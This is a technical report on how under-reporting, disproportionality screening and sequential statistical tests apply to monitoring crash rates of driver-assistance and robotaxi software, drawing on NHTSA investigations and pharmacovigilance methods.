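Tesla filed 2,439 reports in the same period, about 85% of the total, and 83% of its reports came from telemetry. The NTSB's figures imply that telemetry was the source of roughly a quarter of the other companies' reports. Nine carmakers filed fewer than ten reports each, although Level 2 systems are common outside Tesla. A study of nine other manufacturers, which account for 80% of US passenger vehicles, found that 54% of their 2023 models could keep themselves centred in a lane, and such cars also have adaptive cruise control.

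Some of the gap may be real, since the systems differ in ability and Tesla's customers may use theirs for more miles. The NTSB considered the gap too large for these differences to explain fully and concluded that Level 2 crashes are probably under-reported. It recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer has to report.

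### What Tesla's telemetry misses

NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation, EA22002, that Tesla's own data have gaps too. According to the closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), NHTSA analysed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. It set aside 489 for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault, Autopilot not being in use, or insufficient data. The other 467 were reported to NHTSA through several channels.

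| Source | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA | 12 |
| Tesla | 259 |
| Early-warning reports of deaths and injuries | 10 |
| SGO reports and media reports | 421 |
| Total without duplicates | 467 |

The four counts add up to 702, which means that many of the 467 crashes appear on more than one list. Complaints and early-warning reports together account for at most 22 crashes, or less than 5%. If NHTSA had relied on those two sources alone, as the carmakers' trade association proposes, it would initially have learned of very few of the crashes.

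A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), explains why Tesla does not learn of every crash. To report one, the car needs a mobile signal and an antenna that survives the impact. Tesla also receives data largely from crashes that fire a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the mechanism that raises the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. In national data for 2021, only 18% of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telemetry had not revealed, and warned that the gaps affect even severe crashes.

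The 18% figure covers all makes of car and all kinds of road, and seat-belt tensioners can fire when airbags do not, so it can't be taken as the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla knows of. Many crashes without an airbag deployment also fall below the SGO's threshold for Level 2 systems. The most concerning crashes are those in which someone, such as a cyclist or an occupant, goes to hospital but the impact was too light to fire an airbag or a tensioner.

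Tesla usually publishes its crash rates as miles per pyrotechnic deployment, which is at least a consistent definition. Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked depended mainly on customer claims, so NHTSA did not rely on simply comparing report counts between brands. It also examined how the crashes happened, including how long a hazard had been visible and whether an attentive driver could have avoided it.

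Police records of human driving are incomplete as well. NHTSA estimated that police records missed about 60% of the US crashes in 2019 that only damaged property, and about 32% of those that injured someone. The true totals would then be about 2.5 times the police count for property-damage crashes and about 1.5 times for injury crashes. A robotaxi operator that reports nearly every crash, however minor, will look worse than it should when compared with an uncorrected count for human drivers.

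Late reports cause a temporary version of the same problem. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had opened an audit after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Suppose 60% of each month's reports arrive promptly and the rest arrive six months later. The latest month will always seem to have 40% fewer crashes than a month from last year, even if nothing has changed. It is fairer to compare how many reports had arrived by the same point after each month ended.

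### Estimating the unseen crashes from two lists

When two sources record the same kind of event, their overlap helps estimate how many events both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose telemetry finds 40 crashes in a city, police records contain 50, and 20 crashes are on both lists. Telemetry found 20 of the 50 police cases, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all crashes, its 40 cases imply a total of 100. In general,

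estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (40 × 50) / 20 = 100.

The two lists together contain 70 different crashes, so about 30 are on neither. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 75 to 120 for the total number of crashes.

The calculation assumes that crashes on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. But a violent crash is more likely both to set off the airbags and to bring the police. Suppose there were 25 severe crashes and 150 minor ones. Each source independently recorded 80% of the severe crashes, while telemetry recorded 20 of the minor ones and the police recorded 30.

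| | Telemetry | Police | Both | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Minor | 20 | 30 | 4 | 150 |
| All | 40 | 50 | 20 | 175 |

The bottom row has the same three counts as before, but the true total is 175 and the number of unseen crashes is 105 instead of 30. Applying the formula separately to severe and minor crashes would give the right answer for each, but only if the records describe severity well and severity is the only thing linking the lists. Automatic emergency calls create another link, because the car's own crash detection then helps to bring the police.

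Dependence between the two sources can also make the estimate too high. If drivers call the police mainly when the car has not called for help itself, fewer crashes will appear in both sources than if the reports were independent. Failing to match records of the same crash also raises the estimate. If redacted details prevented the analyst from recognising 5 of the 20 shared crashes, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.

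The EA22002 figures show how badly the method can mislead when the sources are not independent. The two large lists had 259 and 421 crashes. Given the total of 467 and the sizes of the two small lists, the large lists must have shared between 213 and 235 crashes. The formula then gives a total of between 464 and 512 relevant crashes, with at most about 45 missing from both large lists. However, the lists are not independent, because SGO reports about Teslas come mostly from Tesla, which also supplied the other list. A crash that Tesla never learned about would probably be missing from both, so we can learn little from the large overlap about how many such crashes there were.

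A third source, such as insurance claims, would let an analyst estimate some of the dependence between pairs of lists. More lists would not help to count crashes that none of them could record, such as a light knock against a parked car whose owner never finds out who did it. It is therefore safer to treat a capture-recapture estimate as a rough guide, and usually as a minimum when severe crashes tend to appear on every list.

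### When detection changes

Under-reporting does more harm to comparisons when the share of incidents reported changes than when it stays constant. If half of the crashes go unreported for both the old and the new software, the ratio between their reported crash rates is still right on average, although the analyst has fewer crashes to work with.

Suppose a fleet has 100 reportable crashes every quarter over the same number of miles, and the company learns of 50. It then improves its telemetry and learns of 80 the next quarter. The reported crash rate rises by 60%, but the cars are as safe as before. A fall in the share of crashes reported is more dangerous because it can hide a real increase. If that share fell from 80% to 50% while true crashes rose from 100 to 160, the company would count 80 crashes in both quarters.

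Dividing each count by the share of incidents reported corrects the error, but only if the shares are accurate. In the first case, if the company had actually been learning of 60% of crashes before the improvement, its 50 reports would have represented about 83 crashes. The 80 reports afterwards would still represent 100, so the true crash rate would have risen by 20%.

It is usually better to keep the definition of a detected crash constant. When new telemetry starts sending data on lighter impacts, the analyst can continue to count separately the crashes that the old telemetry would have caught, such as those with an airbag deployment. If that count stays level while the total jumps, better detection probably explains the increase. Deaths are another useful check because they usually become known without telemetry, but the BlueCruise cases show that the company may still hear of them late.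 Without Ford's help, the police and the NTSB could not have established that BlueCruise was on in those cases.

If NHTSA adopts the NTSB's recommendation, reported crashes would show this kind of increase at every manufacturer that now relies on customers to report them. The increase would be gradual because the requirement would apply only to new cars. For some years, a brand's newest models could seem to crash more than its older ones only because more of their crashes were reported.

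If a retrained driving model is released in the same update as better crash detection, updated cars will report a larger share of their crashes than cars still waiting for the update. The new model will then look worse even if it drives as well as the old one. A developer can avoid this by releasing the improved detection first and recording a few weeks of crashes with the old driving model before replacing it.

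## Screening reports for unusual patterns

An analyst who has crash reports but no mileage can still check whether one kind of crash makes up a larger share of the reports on one software version than of those on other versions. If construction zones account for a fifth of the reports on one version but only a twentieth of those on the others, that version deserves a closer look. In pharmacovigilance this pattern is called disproportionality, and medicine regulators routinely screen for it because their databases lack exposure data.

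*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) calls a high result a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a signal in the full sense only after someone has read the reports and found a causal link plausible.

### Three measures from one table

Suppose a developer has 60 crash reports on a new version and 600 on all its other versions.

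| | Construction-zone crashes | Other crashes | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | *a* = 12 | *b* = 48 | 60 |
| Other versions | *c* = 30 | *d* = 570 | 600 |
| Total | 42 | 618 | 660 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of construction crashes in the new version's reports by their share in the other reports:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 20% / 5% = 4.

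The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses the number of construction crashes per other crash:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (12 × 570) / (48 × 30) = 4.75.

The information component (IC) compares the observed count with the count expected if crash type had nothing to do with version. Construction crashes make up 42 of the 660 reports, so 60 reports should include about 60 × 42 / 660 = 3.8 of them. Analysts usually add 0.5 to both counts and take the logarithm to base 2:

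IC = log₂[(12 + 0.5) / (3.8 + 0.5)] ≈ 1.5.

An IC of 0 means that the observed and expected counts match, and each additional point means that the ratio of observed to expected doubles. Here the new version has nearly three times as many construction crashes as expected. This ratio is lower than the PRR of 4, mainly because the expected count includes the new version's own crashes.

With only 12 construction crashes, chance could have moved these figures a good deal. *Pharmacovigilance of esketamine nasal spray* gives the usual 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio:

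exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)],

which runs from 2.3 to 9.9. The corresponding interval for the PRR runs from 2.2 to 7.4, and for the IC from 0.6 to 2.2. All three exclude "no difference", so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Anyone recalculating a published PRR should check which formula was used. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the PRR the other way round, as the product's share of reports on one event divided by its share of reports on all other events. That gives 3.7 here instead of 4.

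### What cancels out and what does not

The number of reports on a type of crash depends on how far the version drove, how often it had such crashes, and what share of them somebody reported. Mileage affects both cells in a row of the table equally, so it cancels out of the odds ratio.

Much of the effect of under-reporting also cancels out. If the company learns of twice as many of the new version's crashes of every kind, *a* and *b* both double and the ratios between shares stay the same. If people are twice as likely to report construction crashes, whatever the version, *a* and *c* both double, which leaves the odds ratio at 4.75 but lowers the PRR from 4 to 3.5.

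Under-reporting does not cancel out of the ratio when it depends on the combination of version and crash type. Suppose the new version arrives with a sensor update that detects light contact with traffic cones. Its construction reports will rise while its other reports stay level, so the ratio will rise even if the car drives as before. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) makes a similar distinction between general publicity about a medicine and publicity about one reaction. General publicity distorts disproportionality less than it distorts a plain count of reports, because it tends to bring in reports of every kind, but this does not apply to publicity about one reaction.

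Comparing brands is riskier than comparing versions of one company's system. Tesla's telemetry mainly detects violent impacts, while most other carmakers rely more on people contacting them, so two equally safe brands could have quite different mixes of reported crashes.

### A false signal from an improvement

Because mileage cancels out, the same table, with the same high ratio, can have two very different explanations. If the new version in the example drove a tenth as far as the others, its construction crashes were four times as frequent per mile as theirs. If it drove 40% as far, its construction crashes were exactly as frequent as theirs and its other crashes were 79% less frequent.

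Suppose a new version halves every other type of crash and leaves construction crashes unchanged. Over the same distance as the older versions, it would have 30 construction crashes and 285 others. The construction share rises from 5% to 9.5%, which gives a PRR of 1.9 with an interval from 1.2 to 3.1. An analyst relying on that interval would report a problem with the new version, even though it is no worse for any type of crash and much better overall. The lower end of the IC's interval is just below 0, so the IC gives no false signal here, but it would with twice as many reports.

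Retraining on fleet data is likely to produce such cases, because it mainly removes the faults that the evaluation software detects. In the earlier example, crossing incidents became less frequent but came to make up most of the total, so a disproportionality screen would flag them. It would be wrong to treat the flag as evidence of a regression, but it would be a useful guide to which faults the retraining had done less to fix.

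The opposite error, missing a real increase, is more dangerous. If a new version doubles the number of crashes of every type, each type's share stays the same and every ratio stays at 1. The European Medicines Agency suggests also watching the total number of reports on each product, which can reveal problems such as a manufacturing fault. But that total also rises when more people use the product, so the analyst still needs to know the exposure.

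### Why small counts need shrinkage

Suppose a version has one report of a car driving into a flooded underpass, and the expected count is 0.02. The raw ratio is 50, far above anything in the construction example, but it is based on a single event. A database with thousands of combinations will contain many such cases, and ranking by raw ratio would put them at the top of the list.

Shrinkage pulls such estimates towards "no difference", more strongly when there are fewer data. Adding 0.5 to both counts is a simple way to do it. The estimate for the flood report is then (1 + 0.5) / (0.02 + 0.5) = 2.9, about the same as for the construction crashes. The intervals still differ greatly. For the flood report, the IC's interval runs from −2.3 to 3.2, so the version could have far fewer such crashes than expected or far more.

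R Documentation's *ic {pvda}* explains that the added halves act as a Bayesian prior. The analyst starts as though half an event had already occurred where half was expected. The lower end of the interval can never rise above 0 with only one or two reports, however rare the event, but the prior has little influence once there are 12.

Some studies, such as *Metformin-associated diarrhea in FAERS*, leave out the shrinkage and calculate an approximate interval. In the construction example, that would raise the lower end of the IC's interval from 0.6 to 1.1. The shortcut makes the evidence look stronger, and the difference grows as counts get smaller.

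A more elaborate method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker (MGPS), estimates its prior from how the ratios of observed to expected counts vary across the whole database, and uses that prior to adjust each ratio. If nearly all combinations have ratios close to 1, an extreme ratio based on two reports shrinks substantially toward 1.

Tan and colleagues object to reducing these estimates to "signal" or "no signal". Two combinations might both have an estimated ratio of 1.5, one with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65. Both count as signals, but the first is compatible with almost no effect or a very large one, so an investigator needs the whole interval to decide what to look at first.

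### Thresholds and how well they work

Most screening systems combine a threshold for the measure with a minimum number of reports, usually three. Another common rule for the PRR requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4 (chi-square measures how far the table departs from chance). The construction example passes, with a chi-square of about 18.

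*Adverse drug reaction signal detection via the long short-term memory model* (Cao, Chi and colleagues, 2025) tested four measures on reports from Guangdong, China. The test included 448 positive cases that experts had confirmed through on-site investigation and 1,928 negative cases.

| Measure | Threshold, with at least three reports | True cases found | False alarms among negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|
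| ROR | Lower 95% bound above 1 | 68% | 41% |
| PRR | Lower 95% bound above 1 | 68% | 42% |
| IC | Lower 95% bound above 0 | 74% | 39% |
| MGPS | Lower 90% bound above 2 | 45% | 15% |

The researchers used these same four methods to select the negative cases, so the false-alarm figures may not hold for an ordinary mix of reports. If they did hold, most alarms would be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 combinations were real problems. The PRR would flag about 68 of them, along with over 4,000 of the 9,900 harmless combinations.

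MGPS appears stricter mainly because its usual threshold is stricter. *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin and colleagues, 2015) tested 15 sets of rules, based on five measures, on reports about 220 products in seven databases. The choice of threshold strongly affected performance, but the choice of measure made no appreciable difference to the achievable performance. A developer might as well use the measure its staff find easiest to understand and put the effort into setting the threshold.

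To reduce false alarms, the European Medicines Agency recommends raising the minimum number of reports rather than the required ratio. It reasons that a real harm may raise the risk only modestly, and a high required ratio would exclude it however many reports came in. This advice suits a large medicine database better than a fleet, where a new version may be replaced before it has five serious crashes of any one type. For severe crashes, a developer could keep the minimum number of reports low and accept more false alarms.

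Performance also varied between databases, so Candore and colleagues advise testing any set of rules on the database where it will be used. A developer could use past regressions to check how soon the rules would have caught each one and how many other alarms they would have raised in the meantime.

### Masking

One heavily reported problem can hide another by raising its share of reports in the comparison group. Suppose the developer in the example also has 200 reports on an old version, 120 of them construction crashes. Adding these to the reports on the other versions raises their construction share from 5% to 18.75%. The new version's 20% now gives a PRR of only 1.07, so the signal disappears.

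A surge of reports on the new version itself can have the same effect. If a viral video about unnecessary braking brings in 180 extra reports on the new version, that version's 12 construction crashes make up only 5% of its 240 reports, and the original PRR of 4 falls to 1.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured masking in 20.7 million US reports for *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of bone tissue death outside the jaw. As a check, they chose 34 medicines with no plausible link to osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines and statins. These should have had odds ratios near 1, but all 34 were below 1, with a median of 0.16. The ratios were low because a few groups of drugs supplied so many osteonecrosis reports that every other drug seemed to have unusually few, not because the 34 medicines protect against the condition. Removing the reports on those groups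 raised the remaining estimates about 2.35-fold.

The remedy for masking is to recalculate every ratio without the dominant product or problem and look for signals it was hiding. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* did this for a class of medicines in which methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports. The study notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. Masking is a greater concern in driving data because Tesla files most of the Level 2 crash reports, so comparing another brand with "all other reports" largely means comparing it with Tesla.

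### Duplicates and uneven reporting

If six of the new version's 12 construction reports were duplicates of the other six, the true count would be 6 out of 54. The PRR would fall to 2.2 and its interval would begin at 0.97, so the evidence would no longer rule out chance. Duplicates are unlikely to spread evenly across crash types, because a serious crash leads to more updates, and reports from more companies, than a minor one.

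Matching case numbers removes only some duplicates. Qi and colleagues first deleted 4.1 million repeated rows this way. They then searched the remaining osteonecrosis records that had usable dates for those with different case numbers but the same drug, treatment dates, sex and country. Nearly 10% appeared to be duplicates. To find duplicate crash reports, an analyst could compare the month, city, vehicle model and what the car hit.

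Lawsuits can distort the figures even more. In the same study, the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil had an odds ratio of 157.9 for osteonecrosis, but lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. Among reports from health professionals the ratio was 6.3, close to the 6.2 in Canadian data and below the 10.5 in Japanese data. The link remained, but litigation had made it look about 25 times as strong. After a well-publicised robotaxi crash, an analyst could likewise separate telemetry reports from those prompted by lawyers or news stories.

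The circumstances in which people use a product can also produce misleading signals. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparent link between SGLT2 inhibitors (a group of diabetes drugs) and sudden kidney injury. The link disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with alternative treatments instead of with all medicines, and later studies suggested that the drugs may protect the kidneys. Similarly, a version of a car's software that reaches the fleet at the height of the roadworks season could falsely appear to have a problem with construction zones.

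Analysts can reduce this problem by calculating the ratio separately for each city or season. The European Medicines Agency reports that calculating ratios within subgroups, especially by age and region, detected more true drug reactions with fewer false alarms in large databases. Hammad and colleagues, who work for the drug company Takeda, warn that small subgroups produce unstable ratios that analysts may over-interpret. This warning matters more for a new version, because 12 construction crashes spread over five cities leave two or three in each.

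### Many comparisons at once

A developer that screens 25 versions for 40 types of crash makes 1,000 comparisons. Even if no version differed from the rest, about 2.5% of the comparisons with many reports would have a 95% interval entirely above 1, which could mean up to 25 false alarms.

The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Qi and colleagues applied it across 432 drug ingredients and also required each signal to pass all four measures. This approach suits a study meant to produce few false positives, but a developer who used it to look for early warnings would miss too many of them.

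A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the analyst ranks the comparisons by *p*-value, from smallest to largest. With *J* comparisons and a target rate *q*, the analyst finds the last comparison whose *p*-value is no more than *q* × rank / *J*, then flags it and every comparison earlier in the ranking. With a target of 5%, no more than about one alarm in twenty should be false on average.

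That guarantee holds for independent comparisons, but shares of the same reports are not independent, because if one type of crash takes up more of a version's reports, the others must take up less. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (Hankin and Bartroff, 2024) notes that in the worst case dependence multiplies the error rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*J*, where *J* is the number of comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons this is about 7.5, so a nominal 5% could become 37%. The paper presents procedures that control the error rate under any form of dependence, even when analysts check the data repeatedly as it arrives, and applies them to the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions.

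### Turning narratives into categories

Before filling in the table, an analyst has to decide which column each crash belongs in. If the form has no suitable field, the analyst has to use the narrative. To code narratives by hand, the analyst first writes a definition of each category, with borderline examples. A closed lane with cones might count as a construction zone, but a parked utility van might not. Two people then code the same reports independently, preferably without knowing the software version, and settle their disagreements.

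Fixed rules can sometimes correct poor categories. MedDRA, the medical vocabulary, has no preferred term for avascular necrosis, a common name for bone death outside the jaw, so these cases share a general term with many jaw cases. Qi and colleagues removed reports under that term if, for example, they also mentioned a problem with the mouth, teeth or jaw, or the patient was being treated for oral cancer. These rules excluded 9,804 of 33,964 reports.

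A language model can apply written definitions to thousands of narratives, but people need to check a sample of its answers. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), Lopez, Boccia and Sessa tested a harder task, judging how likely a drug was to have caused a reaction. Four language-model agents gathered evidence and wrote explanations, which a junior assessor used to assign scores. The resulting classifications matched those of human experts in 79.4% of 1,562 drug–event combinations.

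Raw agreement can make a system look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.587 for the final classifications. Agreement was 85.4% on whether something other than the drug could explain the reaction, but kappa was only 0.269 because chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Crash investigators face a similar question when they ask whether the software or another driver was at fault, so they should be cautious about leaving it to a model. Sorting crashes by location is probably easier, though these results do not measure it.

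Cao and colleagues' own system, a neural network that read each report as text, found 95% of true cases with 4% false alarms. However, its input included assessments by the reporting hospital and the provincial authority, so it may partly have reproduced those assessments. For the same reason, a developer testing a language model on crash narratives should remove any sentence in which an investigator names the cause.

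For rare categories, wrongly including a crash distorts the PRR more than missing one. Suppose a model finds only 60% of construction crashes in every version, but never mislabels another crash as one. In the original example, both shares fall by the same proportion and the PRR stays at 4. If the model instead finds 90% but also mislabels 3% of the other crashes, the PRR falls to 2.8. The older versions have 30 construction crashes and 570 others, so a 3% error rate adds about 17 false construction crashes.

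If the model's error rate differs between versions, it can create a false signal. Suppose 5% of crashes happen in construction zones under every version, but the company used to write "temporary lane closure" and now writes "construction zone". If the model recognises only half of the older descriptions and all of the new ones, the PRR will be 2. The hand-checked sample therefore needs enough reports from both old and new versions to compare the model's error rates.

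## Testing for a rise in crash rates as miles accumulate

A developer that logs the miles driven on each version can test the crash rate directly, without relying on shares of reports. It will want to repeat the test every week so that a dangerous version doesn't stay on the road longer than necessary. An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for weekly testing because it limits false alarms only if the analyst looks at the data once.

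### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose a new version is exactly as safe as the old one, and an analyst tests for a difference at the usual 5% level. A single look has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A second look after twice as many miles raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 8%. Five evenly spaced looks raise it to 14%, and weekly looks for a year raise it to about 32%. An analyst who kept looking forever would eventually get a false alarm. The one-year figure would be higher if the 52 tests were independent, but each weekly look mostly reuses data from earlier looks.

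Repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false alarm, and sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. One approach is to cap the total chance of a false alarm, for example at 5%, and divide it among the looks. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes a version in which each look's share depends on how much of the planned data has arrived. Another approach, which suits continuous monitoring, is to track how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another.

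### Wald's test for a doubled rate

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. To use it on crashes, let μ be the number expected at the old rate over the miles driven so far, and *k* the number that happened. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the log of the likelihood ratio for a doubled rate against an unchanged one is

ln[e^(−2μ)(2μ)^k / (e^(−μ)μ^k)] = *k* ln 2 − μ.

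Each crash adds 0.69 to this figure, and each stretch of driving in which one crash was expected subtracts 1. If α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and β the chance of missing a real doubling, the upper limit is approximately ln[(1 − β)/α] and the lower limit ln[β/(1 − α)]. With 5% false alarms and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real doubling), the upper limit is ln 16, or about 2.77, and the lower limit is about −1.56. The analyst raises an alarm at the upper limit, concludes at the lower limit that the rate has not doubled, and otherwise keeps collecting data.

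If the rate has doubled, two crashes happen on average for each one expected, so the figure rises by 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.386 per expected crash. It reaches 2.77 after about 7.2 expected crashes, or about 14 actual crashes. At a baseline of 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, this takes 9 million miles. A version that drives 0.4 million miles a week, about a tenth of the earlier example's fleet, would need about 22 weeks.

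If the whole fleet ran the new version, it would cover 9 million miles in just over two weeks. The test would still signal after about seven extra crashes. But if reports arrived two weeks late, about six extra injury crashes would occur during the delay, compared with fewer than one in the slow rollout.

A rise in rare crashes is much harder to detect. If one kind of crash has a baseline of 0.02 per million miles, detecting a doubling takes about 360 million miles. The version driving 0.4 million miles a week would take 17 years to cover that distance, and the entire fleet would take almost two years.

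These times are averages that depend on a steady crash rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing surroundings can break the usual assumptions of constant rates and independent events. An analyst therefore has to restart or adapt the test at each update.

### When the size of the rise is unknown

Wald's test also requires the analyst to guess the size of the increase in advance. If the crash rate has tripled, the test for a doubling still works well, reaching its upper limit after about 2.6 expected crashes. But if the rate has risen by half, the test has roughly a 60% chance of reaching the lower limit first and wrongly clearing the version.

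Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, give this weakness as the reason why vaccine researchers developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It replaces the guess with whichever increase fits the data best, which is *k*/μ. When *k* exceeds μ, the statistic is

μ − *k* + *k* ln(*k*/μ),

and otherwise it is 0. Choosing the best-fitting increase at every look gives chance more opportunities, so the limit has to be higher than Wald's.

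*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact limits for a 5% chance of a false alarm. The limit rises with the maximum length of monitoring, from 3.63 if monitoring stops at 20 expected events to 3.95 if it stops at 100. With the shorter maximum, the test has a 92% chance of detecting a doubled rate, and detection takes 7.0 expected events on average. That is close to the 7.2 for Wald's test, which, unlike this one, requires a guess at the size of the increase.

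The standard MaxSPRT can signal after a single event. In the driving example, one injury crash in the first 12,000 miles or so would be enough. Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring at least four events before a signal, which lowers the limit from 3.63 to 3.18 because the first three events can no longer cause a false alarm. Requiring six events instead of one raises the chance of detecting a doubled crash rate from 92% to 95% and cuts the average time to a signal from 7.0 to 6.6 expected events. The analyst has to recalculate the limit to get these gains, since adding a minimum to the old limit only makes the test less likely to signal.

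Postponing the first look is a bad substitute. If the rate has tripled, delaying the first test until ten events would be expected raises the average detection time from 2.7 to 10.0 expected events. A minimum-event rule for the statistical test also shouldn't stop anyone from investigating a single fatal crash.

In the earlier example, the new version had eight crashes where the old one would have had four. The MaxSPRT statistic is then 4 − 8 + 8 ln 2 = 1.5, well below the threshold of 3.18. An ordinary one-off test would treat nine crashes as significant, but this sequential test would need eleven. Eight crashes are too few for either test, but they are a reason to keep watching closely.

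### When the rise may start later

A version may drive safely for months and then become more dangerous when it enters a new city or when pedestrians change how they behave around it. Suppose it has had 20 crashes where 20 were expected, and the analyst has kept Wald's calculation running without a lower limit. The figure is now −6.1. If the crash rate then doubles, the figure will take about 23 expected crashes to reach 2.77, instead of the 7.2 it would take from zero.

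The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, prevents the deficit by never letting the total fall below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ),

where ℓₜ is the latest week's contribution to the log-likelihood ratio. Safe driving in spring therefore cannot offset crashes in autumn. After an alarm, the analyst can reset the total to zero and continue. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the method inside the car, to detect when a model that predicts other vehicles' paths meets unfamiliar situations. Setting separate limits for different modes detected changes faster than a single limit, with no more false alarms.

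A CUSUM that runs indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm, so analysts choose its limit by how often they can tolerate one. With a limit of 2.77, a false alarm comes about once every 50 expected crashes, or every four months for a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter. Raising the limit by 2.3 makes false alarms at least ten times rarer but delays detection of a doubled crash rate by about six expected crashes.

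### Testing two versions side by side

The tests so far compare a version with a baseline rate, and an error in that rate can cause a false alarm or hide a real increase. Software companies often avoid the problem with a canary test, in which they randomly assign users to the current software or a release candidate. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) presents a way to compare the two versions' error counts continuously. If busy times make errors more frequent in both versions equally, each version's share of the errors doesn't change.

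Suppose a random 10% of the fleet's miles are on the new version. If the versions are equally safe, each crash has a 10% chance of involving the new one. If the new version's crash rate is double, that chance is 2 in 11, or 18%. The analyst can place an imaginary £1 bet on a doubled rate. Each crash multiplies the stake by 1.82 if it involves the new version and by 0.91 if it does not. If the versions are equally safe, the bet is fair, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The analyst can therefore raise an alarm at £20. Statisticians call this test anytime-valid because the 5% limit holds no matter how often anyone looks or when the test ends.

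If the new version's crash rate has doubled, the stake, growing at its average pace, reaches £20 after about 98 crashes across the fleet. About 18 of these involve the new version, which will have driven 11 million miles in 28 weeks. Wald's test takes only 22 weeks, partly because its limit is less strict and partly because this test also allows for chance in the number of crashes on the old version.

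Other tests of this kind are designed for slightly different questions. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) gives a continuously updated range for the total expected number of events, and applies it to an experiment in which a company wanted to abandon a change as soon as it increased customer service calls. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) uses the waiting times between errors and does not assume a Poisson process, but it still treats the waits as independent draws from one distribution.

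### Watching many kinds of crash

A developer that tests 40 kinds of crash at once needs a stricter limit for each. Dividing the 5% allowance for false alarms equally among them raises the upper limit of Wald's test from ln 16 to ln 640, or 6.46. Detecting a doubling then takes about 17 expected crashes instead of 7.2, an increase of only 2.3 times. Splitting the data slows detection much more. If the baseline of 0.8 crashes per million miles divides evenly among the 40 kinds, each has a baseline of 0.02, and detecting a doubling in one of them takes about 840 million miles.

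Hankin and Bartroff's sequential procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. The strongest result at any moment must pass the strictest threshold, and once the analyst flags it, the next strongest must pass a slightly easier one. The procedure also stops testing a data stream when the evidence that nothing is wrong is strong enough. In simulations with ten related streams of yes-or-no data, it needed an average of 36 to 55 observations per stream, while a fixed-sample test needed 97 to 113 to miss equally few real effects.

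Hankin and Bartroff also simulated amnesia reports for 1,800 medicines from their average yearly rates in the UK's Yellow Card database, because the regulator did not release the exact timing of the real reports. The procedure looked for medicines whose share of amnesia reports was unusually high, and the medical literature had already linked some of those it flagged to amnesia. They presented one typical run because the simulation was demanding, but one run is too little to establish how reliably the procedure would work on real reports.

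For a fleet, the main drawback is that the procedure stops monitoring a kind of crash once its rate looks normal. A developer could use the procedure to rule out an early rise in a version's crash rate, then start a CUSUM to detect later changes.

### How the tests performed on vaccines and medicines

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health-care organisations, adopted regular sequential testing, known as rapid cycle analysis, in 2005. Reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, increased after the meningitis vaccine Menactra came into use. The Datalink's analysis found no association, which supported continuing the vaccinations. It did find more seizures after a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and doctors went back to giving the chickenpox vaccine separately.

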